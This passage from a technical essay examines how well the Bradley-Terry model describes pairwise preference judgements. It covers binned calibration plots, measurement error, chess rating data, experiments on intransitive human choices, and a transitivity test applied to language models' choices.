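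None of these studies plots repeated human votes on individual pairs against an independently measured quality gap. One obstacle is the number of judgements needed. Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes 97 judgements to estimate a preference rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Their 512 pairs would therefore require nearly 50,000 human judgements, and researchers would still need an independent way to measure the gap.

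## What can a binned preference-rate plot show, and what can it hide?

Anthropic's test of its reward models used a binned preference-rate plot, which groups pairs of items by the quality gap between them and shows the average preference rate in each group. The points can follow the logistic curve even when people's choices contain cycles, so a close match doesn't establish that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. The points can also miss the curve when the model is exactly right.

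### Building the plot

The analyst chooses a measure of the gap, either fitted or independent, and calculates it for every pair. If the analyst always subtracts the lower score from the higher one, the plot starts near 50% and rises. If the order within each pair is random, gaps can be negative and the plot forms a full S-shaped curve centered on zero. The analyst sorts the pairs by gap, divides them into bins, and calculates the preference rate in each bin, then adds an interval for chance variation and draws the model's predicted curve. A bin with 100 independent judgements and a 70% preference rate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%.

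Narrow bins contain few judgements, so their averages are noisy. Wide bins cause a different problem, because the average of a curve over a range can differ from its height in the middle. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true and one bin covers gaps spread evenly from 0 to 4 log-odds units. The curve's height at the midpoint is 88%, but the average preference rate in the bin is 83%. If an analyst plots the bin at its midpoint, the model will appear to be off by 5 percentage points. The analyst can avoid this by comparing the observed rate with the average of the predicted rates for the pairs in the bin.

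Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, studied how the choice of bins affects reliability diagrams, which plot how often an event happened against its forecast probability. A binned preference-rate plot becomes a reliability diagram if the analyst replaces each gap with the preference rate the model predicts for it. For 86 forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, splitting the same data into 9, 10 or 11 bins produced drastically different diagrams. More data doesn't solve this if the number of bins stays fixed, because each bin still averages over a stretch of the curve. The best number of equally filled bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, so a thousand times as many judgements would need ten times as many bins.

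Their alternative, the isotonic reliability diagram, derives the bins from the data. An algorithm sorts the cases by forecast, then merges neighbours whose observed rates fall when they should rise and gives them their average rate. It repeats this until the rates never fall. If four equally large groups of pairs, in order of increasing gap, have preference rates of 55%, 62%, 58% and 70%, the algorithm merges the middle two at 60%. The result is a staircase in which each flat step is a bin. For one set of rain forecasts, a single step at 48% covered every forecast from 40% to 81%.

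An isotonic diagram assumes that the true rate never falls as the gap widens. If it did fall, the plot would show a flat step, as *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out. The diagram is a good way to check whether predicted rates match observed ones, but unlike ordinary bins, it can't test whether preference rates rise with the gap.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also distinguish confidence bands from consistency bands. A confidence band surrounds the observed rates and shows where the true rates might be, while a consistency band surrounds the predicted curve and shows how far the observed rates would stray from it by chance if the predictions were correct. To make a consistency band for the Bradley-Terry model, an analyst can repeatedly simulate votes from the predicted preference rates and redraw the plot each time.

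### What the plot can establish

Chess provides the largest worked example. In Arpad Elo's rating system, which the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses, player A's expected score against player B is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the players' ratings and a draw counts as half a win. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one log-odds unit is about 174 points. The rating gap is a fitted gap, since ratings come from game results, but a player's rating before a game depends only on earlier games. The plot therefore compares predictions with results that had no part in producing them.

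Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, made this plot from 1.54 million games played between 2007 and 2010, nearly all the games FIDE used for its ratings in that period. The higher-rated player's average score rose monotonically with the rating gap, but the plot also revealed a calibration error. Players with a 240-point lead should have scored 80% but scored about 76%, which the formula predicts for a 200-point lead. Players with a 180-point lead should have scored 73% but scored about 70%, which matches a 150-point lead. Across the whole range, favourites scored as if their lead were about 5/6 of its nominal size, and the logistic curve fitted very well when Sonas multiplied every gap by that fraction.

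A plot can also show whether preference rates level off below 100%. FIDE treated every gap above 400 points as exactly 400, which capped the expected score at 92%. Sonas first plotted a separate point for each whole-number gap, but the points for large gaps were too noisy to show whether the curve levelled off. Only 60 games had a gap of exactly 682 points. When he grouped the gaps into spans of 10 points, the plot showed that players with leads of 700 to 900 points typically scored 98% to 100%. If blunders or upsets do impose a ceiling in chess, it is well above 92%.

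All of these findings are about averages. If half the pairs in a bin have a preference rate of 50% and the other half have a rate of 90%, the bin's average is 70%, and a model that predicts 70% for every pair in it looks perfect. Even a reward model that gives every response the same score, and so can't tell better responses from worse ones, is perfectly calibrated if the order of each pair is random, because it predicts 50% for every pair and the first response wins half the time.

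### Random error in the gap flattens the curve

Suppose the quality gap really does determine the preference rate, but the analyst measures the gap with error. The measured gap is then $G = \Delta + e$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap and $e$ is random error. The reliability of the measurement is the share of the variation in $G$ that comes from true differences:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

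In pairs with a large measured gap, the error tends to have increased the gap. If the true gaps and the errors are both normal and centered on zero, the average true gap among pairs with measured gap $G$ is only $\rho G$. This is regression dilution, in which random error in the horizontal-axis variable flattens the fitted slope.

With a reliability of 0.5, pairs with a measured gap of 2 log-odds units have an average true gap of 1. The logistic curve predicts a preference rate of 88% at a gap of 2 and 73% at a gap of 1. The observed rate is a little below 73% because the true gaps of these pairs vary around 1 and the curve flattens as the gap grows, so pairs above 1 raise the rate less than pairs below 1 lower it. If the true gaps across all pairs have a standard deviation of 1, the observed rate is about 71%. An analyst who didn't know about the measurement error would conclude that people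 respond to quality much more weakly than they do.

Mark Glickman's Glicko rating system has a correction for the second, smaller effect. His description of a later version, *glicko boost*, multiplies the rating gap by

$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2\,RD^2/\pi^2}}, \qquad q = \frac{\ln 10}{400},$$

where $RD$ is the uncertainty of the opponent's rating. *An Augmented Rating System for Test cricket* (2026) explains the fraction under the root as the variance of the opponent's rating relative to the variance of the logistic curve. An uncertainty of 100 points shrinks the gap by 5%, and 200 points shrinks it by 16%. The formula treats the rating as correct on average, so it doesn't undo the larger effect, in which a wide measured gap overstates the true one.

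Regression dilution could explain Sonas's factor of 0.83. If it were the only cause, rating gaps would have a reliability of about 0.83. In a 2002 article for ChessBase, he had suspected that uncertainty in the ratings was where Elo's calculations went wrong. His 2011 article instead describes the ratings as stretched too far from the average, which would be a systematic error. A reader commenting on that article suggested that the 92% cap inflated strong players' ratings, because they gained points whenever they scored above 92% against much weaker opponents. The plot alone can't distinguish these explanations, since each makes the observed curve shallower.

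Mark Glickman and Albyn Jones had found the same flattening in 1999, according to Bendre, Maharaj and colleagues (2022) in *On the Probability of Magnus Carlsen reaching 2900*. Glickman and Jones estimated a multiplier for the rating gap in several groups of players, and in every group the best estimate was below 1. It was 0.95 for players rated 2200 to 2700 and 0.59 for players rated 1400 to 1600. A 200-point lead should produce a score of 76%, but with those multipliers it produces 75% in the stronger group and 66% in the weaker one. Bendre and colleagues take this to mean that ratings should change faster after each game. A rating that lags behind a player's real strength is another source of error in the gap.

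### Averages over different kinds of pairs

These two groups have different curves, and a plot that pools them shows a curve between the two. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) separates the bins by both players' ratings, using games from 2017 to 2019. The table shows the results for players rated 1900 to 1999.

| Opponents' ratings | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1400–1499 | 92% | 86.6% |
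| 1400–1699 | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| 1600–1899 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| 2000–2299 | 25.7% | about 30% |

The first row alone covers 22,150 games, so chance can't explain the difference. The errors were largest when both players were fairly weak, rated about 1400 to 1800, and smaller among strong players. Sonas adds that FIDE couldn't fix the problem by changing the curve. Ratings move whenever results differ from the curve's predictions, so a new curve would produce new ratings, and the mismatch would return.

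Averaging over outcomes can also hide a change. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million classical chess games from 2015 to 2023. After much stronger engines became freely available in late 2020, draws rose by 4.3 percentage points among players with the same ratings as before, while White's win rate fell by 1.7 points and Black's by 2.5. Because a draw counts as half a win, White's average score rose by less than half a percentage point, so a plot of average score against rating gap would barely have changed. A preference plot that counts a tie as half a win for each response can hide a change in the tie rate in the same way.

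### Cycles can leave no trace

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and judge every pair 100 times. Each response wins 70 comparisons against one rival and 30 against the other, for a total of 100 out of 200. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives all three the same score, and every pair goes in the bin with a gap of zero. If the order within each pair is random, the response listed first wins 70% of the time in half the comparisons and 30% in the other half, which averages to the 50% the model predicts. The plot shows a single point that matches the model's prediction, even though that prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points for every pair.

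A plot that covers a wide range of quality can also hide cycles. Suppose nine responses fall into three tiers of three. Within each tier, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each response beats those one tier down 88% of the time and those two tiers down 98% of the time. The fitted scores are then equal within each tier and 2 log-odds units apart between adjacent tiers. The plot has points at gaps of 0, 2 and 4, with rates of 50%, 88% and 98%, all on the logistic curve. Yet 9 of the 36 pairs belong to cycles, so no ranking of the nine responses agrees with the majority choice in every pair.

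More judgements wouldn't reveal the problem, because the cycles cancel in the average. They'd only narrow the intervals around points that already match the prediction.

### Smooth curves from people who never waver

A smooth curve can arise because people are unsure when a choice is close, or because consistent annotators disagree with one another, as the earlier derivation from personal biases showed. Suppose each annotator picks response A only if its advantage in clarity over B exceeds a personal minimum. If these minimums follow a logistic distribution across annotators, the pooled preference rate follows the logistic curve exactly.

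When 70% of judgements favour A at a given gap, every annotator may be wavering with the same 70% preference, or annotators may disagree with each other but each choose consistently. If each annotator judged the pair again, the probability of repeating their first choice would be 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) in the first case and 100% in the second. The plot is the same in both cases, and most preference data sets can't distinguish them because they have no repeated judgements by the same person.

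### Fitting and plotting the same votes

If an analyst estimates scores from a set of votes and then plots the same votes against the score gaps, some agreement between the votes and the scores is guaranteed, because the fit maximizes the probability of those votes.

A binned plot can match the Bradley-Terry curve even when the responses don't differ in quality, if it shows the same votes used to fit the scores. Suppose ten responses are identical and annotators compare each pair ten times, choosing at random. Some responses win more often by luck, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives them higher scores. The highest and lowest scores will typically be about 0.6 log-odds units apart, which predicts that the top response beats the bottom one 65% of the time. In the votes used for fitting, it will have done so about 65% of the time on average. Pairs with other score gaps will also lie close to the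 curve on average, because the scores were fitted to the same lucky wins that the plot shows. If the annotators voted again, the preference rate would be 50% at every gap.

Checking a fitted curve against the data used to fit it can become completely circular when the fitting method is flexible. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that an isotonic fit has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it. Each flat step of the fit is the average of the outcomes in that step, so the predicted and observed rates are equal by construction.

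### Why the shape doesn't identify the link function

Stretching some parts of the horizontal axis and compressing others can turn any increasing curve into any other increasing curve with the same range. Suppose preference rates are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points on some rating scale, so that they lie on a straight line. Relabelling those gaps as 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20 puts the same rates on a logistic curve, and relabelling them as 0.25, 0.52, 0.84 and 1.28 puts them on a cumulative normal curve. Without a reason to believe that each rating point represents the same amount of quality, none of these is the correct version.

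On a latent quality scale, however, the gaps must also add up across items, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. An analyst can change the unit of chess ratings and adjust the curve to compensate, as Ben-Moshe and Genesove note, but stretching only part of the scale would generally break these sums. The analyst therefore has to identify the link function from how the preference rates for three or more items combine, which a plot of rates against gaps doesn't show.

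Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The logistic curve then predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, and the cumulative normal curve predicts 99.5%. A straight line would give 130%, so it has to be cut off at 100%. The curves are much harder to tell apart at the earlier rates of 70% and 60%, where the straight line predicts 80% and the other two predict about 78%.

The history of chess ratings shows how little we may learn from a plot's shape. Sonas argued in 2002, using data from only the strongest players, that a straight line predicted results better than Elo's curve. In 2011 he repeated the analysis on games in which both players were rated at least 2200 and again saw a straight line. When he included the other 80% of games, the logistic curve reappeared, and he withdrew his earlier conclusion. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (2022) describes his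 original proposal as a line that rises steadily up to a 400-point gap and is flat beyond it. Near zero, such a line is hard to distinguish from a logistic curve. A straight line through 50% at a gap of zero and 76% at 200 points is only one percentage point below Elo's curve at 100 points.

### Which pairs and which people the data include

The choice of pairs affects the fitted scores as well as the plot. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the earlier example with observed rates of 70%, 60% and 65%, 100 judgements of each pair gave fitted rates of 65.2%, 55.2% and 69.8%. If annotators with the same preferences judge A against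 C 1,000 times instead, all the fitted gaps shrink, and the rates become 63.0%, 53.0% and 65.7%.

Some ways of collecting data produce a Bradley-Terry pattern regardless of anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two sources, such as a strong language model for winners and a weak one for losers. Suppose the strong model produces response A 30% of the time and response B 20% of the time, while the weak model produces A 10% of the time and B 40%. A appears as the winner over B with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and B appears as the winner over A with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the odds are 6 to 1. These odds equal A's ratio of strong to weak frequency (3) divided by B's ratio (0.5). Every response has such a ratio, so the product rule holds exactly for every three responses. A binned plot of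 these data would match the logistic curve even though nobody had compared any responses.

The intervals are too narrow when the same annotators or prompts recur in the data. Dimitriadis and colleagues caution that their bands assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. For example, if 50 annotators each contribute 20 judgements to a bin with a 70% preference rate, the 95% interval would be about 3 points on either side if all 1,000 judgements were independent. If judgements by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The interval then widens to nearly 5 points on either side, the same as for about 345 independent judgements. Many responses to a single prompt can have the same effect.

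### Checks for each fault

An analyst can remove the direct circularity by estimating scores from some of the votes and plotting the held-out rest, as Anthropic did. In the example of ten identical responses, the held-out plot would be flat at 50%. The result also depends on which votes the analyst holds out. If the analyst holds out random votes on every pair, the three-way cycle still produces equal scores and a correct point at 50%. If the analyst instead holds out all the votes on A against B, the scores have to come from the other two pairs. B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, so the model predicts that B will beat A 84% of the time, but B actually beats A only 30% of the time.

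To correct for regression dilution, the analyst needs two measurements of each gap with independent errors, such as ratings from two separate panels. The analyst sorts the gaps into bins by the first measurement, then plots each bin at the average of the second. The errors in the second measurement didn't affect the sorting, so they average out. With a reliability of 0.5, the bin with a measured gap of 2 moves to 1, where the observed 71% is close to the predicted 73%. This correction removes only random error. Rastogi and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between people's direct comparisons and comparisons derived from their numerical ratings, so both panels' ratings may differ from choices in the same way.

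Splitting the data into separate bins can show differences that an average hides. For chess, Sonas split the games by both players' ratings and left out any combination with fewer than 500 games. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) instead examined correspondence games in which the ratings differed by exactly 50 points, to see how the odds of a draw varied with the players' average rating. Similarly, response pairs with the same score gap could be compared at the top and bottom of the quality range, across types of prompt, or across language models.

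Ben-Moshe and Genesove restricted their data to pairs of players who had met both before and after the engines improved, with the same player as White. The draw rate still rose by about four percentage points, so a change in who played whom couldn't account for most of the increase. The same restriction would help when preference rates appear to change between two batches of annotation, since the second batch may contain different pairs.

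Plotting each annotator separately shows whether a smooth pooled curve comes from steep individual ones, if each person has judged enough pairs. To compare two groups of annotators, Rastogi and colleagues offer a test that assumes no quality scale but needs at least two judgements of each pair from each group. To compute the intervals, an analyst can resample whole annotators or whole prompts instead of single votes, which preserves the correlation among judgements from the same source.

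The product rule needs a separate test, because the bins don't show whether it holds. Under the rule, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero for any three responses. In the 70% cycle they add up to 2.54. With 100 judgements per pair, the standard error of the sum is 0.38, so the sum is nearly seven standard errors from zero. Smaller violations take more data to detect. In the example with rates of 70%, 60% and 65%, the sum is 0.63, which is 1.7 standard errors from zero with 100 judgements per pair and about 2.5 with 200.

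With more items, the analyst can compare the observed and predicted rates for every pair, divide each difference by its standard error, and add the squares. The example of nine responses in three tiers has 36 preference rates and 8 free gaps, so the total would be about 36 − 8 = 28 if the model were correct. With 100 judgements per pair, the observed rate for each of the 9 same-tier pairs differs from the predicted rate by 20 points, or four standard errors. The total is 144, even though the binned plot of the same data lies exactly on the logistic curve.

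## Are people's choices transitive, once chance is allowed for?

Votes can form a cycle by chance even when nobody's preferences are cyclic. In the earlier example with rates of 70%, 60% and 77.8%, nearly one in five sets of three votes formed a cycle, even though the Bradley-Terry model fitted the rates exactly. Psychologists have therefore looked for people who repeat the same cycle when they face the same options many times. They have found few clear cases, even with options designed to produce cycles. The same experiments give stronger evidence against a single latent quality scale than against transitivity.

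### Why counting cycles proves little

Votes form cycles much more often when the choices are close. The table shows the chance of each cycle when each of three annotators judges one pair.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Fits Bradley-Terry? | A over B over C over A | Opposite cycle | Either cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | yes | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 70% | 60% | 77.8% | yes | 9.3% | 9.3% | 18.7% |
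| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | yes | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 60% | 65% | no | 14.7% | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | no | 34.3% | 2.7% | 37.0% |

People who choose by flipping a coin produce more cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) than people who choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 65%. Yet a quality scale fits the coin flippers' choices, because it can rate all three options equally. No scale fits the other group's choices, because A would have to beat C at least as often as it beats B.

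The direction of the cycles is more informative. The product rule makes the two directions equally likely, so an analyst can count the cycles in each direction and test whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce. With rates of 70%, 60% and 65%, about 65% of the cycles go the same way. An 80% chance of detecting that imbalance would require roughly 80 cycles, from about 360 sets of three votes.

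The votes in each set must be independent, because a person who remembers a fixed ranking produces no cycles. An analyst who pools triples also needs a theory that predicts the direction of the departure in each one, because departures in opposite directions cancel if the labels A, B and C are arbitrary. An uneven split rules out the product rule but doesn't rule out a ranking.

Counts become even less informative as the number of items grows. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, credits H. William Morrison with pointing out that only a limited share of triples can be cyclic when someone judges every pair among $k$ items once. The most cyclic person possible has a share of

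$$\frac{k+1}{4(k-2)}.$$

That is 50% for five items but only 26.5% for 51 items, where coin flipping gives 25%.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far someone is from having a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who prefers the higher number in every pair from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, there is one cycle, which runs through 1. If it is preferring 0 to 101, there are 100 three-number cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, reversing a single choice would restore the ranking.

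### Tversky's gambles

Tversky avoided these problems by using a few options that he expected to produce a particular cycle and having each person choose between them many times. He wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced at all. Several earlier experiments had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that majority choices form a ranking.

He started with an employer who cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose X scores 120 and has six years of experience, Y scores 123 and has four years, and Z scores 126 and has two years. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z on experience, but Z over X on intelligence.

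Tversky built five gambles on the same principle. As the chance of winning rises, the prize falls.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook a difference of 1/24 and take the larger prize, but to notice a difference of 4/24 and take the better chance. He tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who chose in this way. Over five weekly sessions, these eight judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make it harder to remember earlier choices.

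Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates imply that the participant would choose a over e 99.7% of the time, but they chose e over a 85% of the time.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violations were significant for five of them by Tversky's test. All the violations were in the direction he had predicted, whereas chance would have produced about as many in the opposite direction. One participant described using almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind, but didn't think it would lead to cycles.

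The eight participants were selected in advance, so they don't represent people in general, but the selection didn't create the cycles, because the main experiment used new choices. The result also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students a single session with three sets of gambles, and 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original set, 6 with a set that doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 with a set that reduced the steps in the prize.

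A second experiment used fictitious college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 undergraduates and spaced the applicants' ranks to match the differences each student had seemed to ignore. Cycles made up 30.7% of the triples. The best-fitting rates that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%, and the employer's rule predicted 30.2%. Each student judged each pair only three times, so the evidence for any one student is weak.

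### Cycles from a person who always has a ranking

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that even a stable majority cycle doesn't show that a person's preferences are cyclic. They describe an academic who meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks three places A, B, C. On Wednesdays she ranks them B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, though her ranking is consistent on any given day. Pooling people with different rankings can also produce a majority cycle.

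They therefore test whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of rankings. At each choice, the person has some ranking in mind and follows it without error, but the ranking can change from one choice to the next. This requires that, for any three options,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1 .$$

If someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both must hold together at least 80% of the time, so A must beat C at least that often. Weak stochastic transitivity would require only 50%. Less extreme rates constrain the mixture less. With 70% and 60%, A may beat C as little as 30% of the time. The three rates in a cycle can add up to at most 200%, so the academic's cycle, with two-thirds in each pair, is the strongest symmetrical one that rankings can produce.

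Tversky's data mostly pass this test. Six participants' observed rates violate at least one of the inequalities, but Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation only for participant 3. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's own significance test used the wrong reference distribution. After their correction, only one participant's violation of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant.

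Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged every pair 20 times in each of three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's, with prizes adjusted to 2007 dollars. Another had cash prizes and equal expected values, and the third had prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Of the 54 data sets, 36 satisfied every inequality and 2 violated them significantly, both from the same student. With a 5% false-positive rate, up to about three significant violations would be expected by chance.

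This experiment also shows that cycle counts can be misleading. Each data set contained 200 triples of single choices, 10 in each of 20 rounds. The two data sets that significantly violated the mixture model had 29 and 46 cycles, but 12 of the data sets that fitted it had more than 29, and one of those had 55.

Failing to reject the mixture is weaker evidence than showing that it holds. When Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of rates outside the mixture, their test detected 77% of them, but it is less sensitive to small violations. For Tversky's participant 1, the largest sum was 1.15, which exceeds the limit by only about one standard error. In 2005, Jay Myung and colleagues compared several models of Tversky's data and favoured his conclusion, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out mixtures of rankings.

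Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, also question the early evidence, pointing out that Tversky's analysis didn't allow participants to have different true orders of preference. *Risky decision making* (2016) adds that random errors on top of changing preferences could explain such results.

The best evidence against transitivity comes from another kind of gamble. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used lotteries built around a paradox in probability. Suppose lottery X pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars with equal chances, Y pays 1, 6 or 8, and Z pays 3, 5 or 7. X has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than Y, Y has the same chance of paying more than Z, and Z has the same chance of paying more than X. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose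 in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern for lotteries of this type, even after they considered explanations based on transitive but variable preferences.

Stable cycles therefore seem possible for people, but the clearest examples involve options that experimenters built to produce them. Even without stable cycles, a latent quality scale may not fit people's choices, because a mixture of rankings can violate the product rule by a wide margin. Participant 1's choices are compatible with changing rankings but clearly incompatible with a Bradley-Terry scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and e over a should add up to zero. They add up to 7.7, which is nearly six standard errors from zero if the 20 choices on each pair were independent.

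### Why similar options break a scale

A single scale also requires strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. People can violate this condition without any cycle in their majority choices, so violations are more common than cycles.

In Tversky's data, some triples of gambles violate the strong condition without forming a cycle. His five gambles form ten triples. For participants 1, 3 and 6, the majority choices form a cycle in five, four and three triples respectively, but the observed rates violate the strong condition in all ten. Participant 8's majority choices contain no cycles, yet three triples violate the condition. Some of these violations are surely due to chance, since a rate near 70% based on 20 choices has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.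 The participants were also selected and the gambles specially built, so the counts don't show how often the condition fails elsewhere.

One explanation is that similar options are easier to compare. Suppose response A explains why the sky is blue, and A′ is the same text with one factual slip corrected. Nearly everyone notices the correction, and A′ wins 98% of the time. Response B takes a different approach, and people split evenly between A and B. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires A′ to beat B at least 98% of the time. But one small correction probably won't persuade many people who prefer B's approach, and A′ might win only 55% of the time. The quality scale doesn't fit these rates because the 98% reflects how easy the comparison was, as well as how much better A′ is.

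Tversky and J. Edward Russo studied this effect of similarity in 1969. In 1994, Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini developed the explanation that when two options are alike in most respects, people give more weight to the remaining difference. Score gaps between near-copies of a response, or of a language model on a leaderboard, might therefore not carry over to other comparisons.

Tversky's 1969 paper gives a formal account of comparisons made one attribute at a time. A person takes the difference between A and B on each attribute, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. The person prefers A if

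$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(A) - u_i(B)\big) > 0 ,$$

where $u_i$ is the value of an option on attribute $i$ and $\phi_i$ converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage. If each $\phi_i$ simply multiplies the difference by a weight, the person might as well have given each option a total score, and the comparison reduces to a single scale.

Other conversions can produce cycles, even when the person uses all the information in every comparison. Suppose an advantage in accuracy counts in full, but an advantage in clarity counts only as its square root. Response A is 1.2 points clearer than B but 1 point less accurate, and B compares with C in the same way. The square root of 1.2 is about 1.10, which outweighs 1, so the person prefers A to B and B to C. A is 2.4 points clearer than C, but this counts as only 1.55 and doesn't make up for being 2 points less accurate, so the person prefers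 C to A.

Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this kind of comparison is transitive only if every $\phi_i$ multiplies its input by a constant. Even a slight departure from this must therefore produce a cycle somewhere, though perhaps only among options that nobody has compared. With two attributes, the two functions must have the same shape, apart from a change of unit. Tversky also showed that with three or more attributes, a probabilistic version of the model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity whenever it satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

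Tversky suggested that people are more likely to form an overall impression of each option when they see the options one at a time, and more likely to compare attributes when they see the attributes one at a time. By that reasoning, an annotator who reads each response to the end before choosing should make choices that fit a single quality scale better than one who goes back and forth between the responses, checking first the facts and then the style.

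### A test for many items at once

With 50 items, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and thousands of triples will miss the strong condition by chance. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, test all the triples together. They calculate each item's average win rate against all the others and sort the items from highest to lowest. For each triple in that order, they measure how far the rate for the outer pair falls short of the larger of the other two rates:

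$$\max\big(\max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\big).$$

If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 65% of the time, the A-to-C rate falls 5 percentage points short of the larger of the other two rates. If the A-to-C rate were 77.8%, the shortfall would be zero. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all triples.

Random variation makes the average shortfall positive even when a single scale is correct, because triples that exceed the requirement count as zero instead of offsetting those that miss it. Chawla and colleagues therefore simulate the shortfall that a single scale would produce. They fit a curve that relates each pair's preference rate to the difference between the two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it passes through 50% at zero and never falls. They then draw 1,000 simulated data sets from the fitted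 rates, with the same number of judgements per pair as in the real data, and recompute the average shortfall for each. They reject the single scale if almost none of the simulations reach the observed shortfall.

They applied the test to choices made by seven open-weight language models. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

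On every task, the models' shortfalls were larger than a single scale predicts, even when Chawla and colleagues analysed each prompt wording and presentation order separately. The excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities. With so many judgements, a difference too small to matter can still be statistically significant.

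Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent noise could have produced these choices, but their simulation doesn't cover every such model. Average win rates only approximate scores, and the paper's derivation relies on the scores being close together. Suppose ten items follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 5, 3, 0.5 and −0.5 and six items at zero. The top item beats the next 88% of the time, and their average win rates differ by 12 points. The item at 0.5 beats the one at −0.5 only 73% of the time, even though their average win rates differ by more, 22 points. A curve that never falls as the win-rate gap grows can't reproduce both results, so the simulated shortfalls may be somewhat too large or too small. This could matter for the smallest excesses but is less likely to explain one of 9 points.

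None of these transitivity results describes human choices. Chawla and colleagues analyse human answers to the self-driving car dilemmas, but only with a mixture model that combines several latent scales. Their table of transitivity tests has no row for humans.

Such a test is difficult with ordinary annotation, as the human data behind the joke task show. The original collection has 4,030 jokes. Each joke appears in 14 pairs, and five annotators judged each pair. If the pairs were chosen at random, and joke B was compared with both A and C, the chance that A was also compared with C is only about 1 in 290. Even when all three pairs were judged, five votes per pair are far too few to measure a shortfall of several percentage points.

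### Human votes on language-model output

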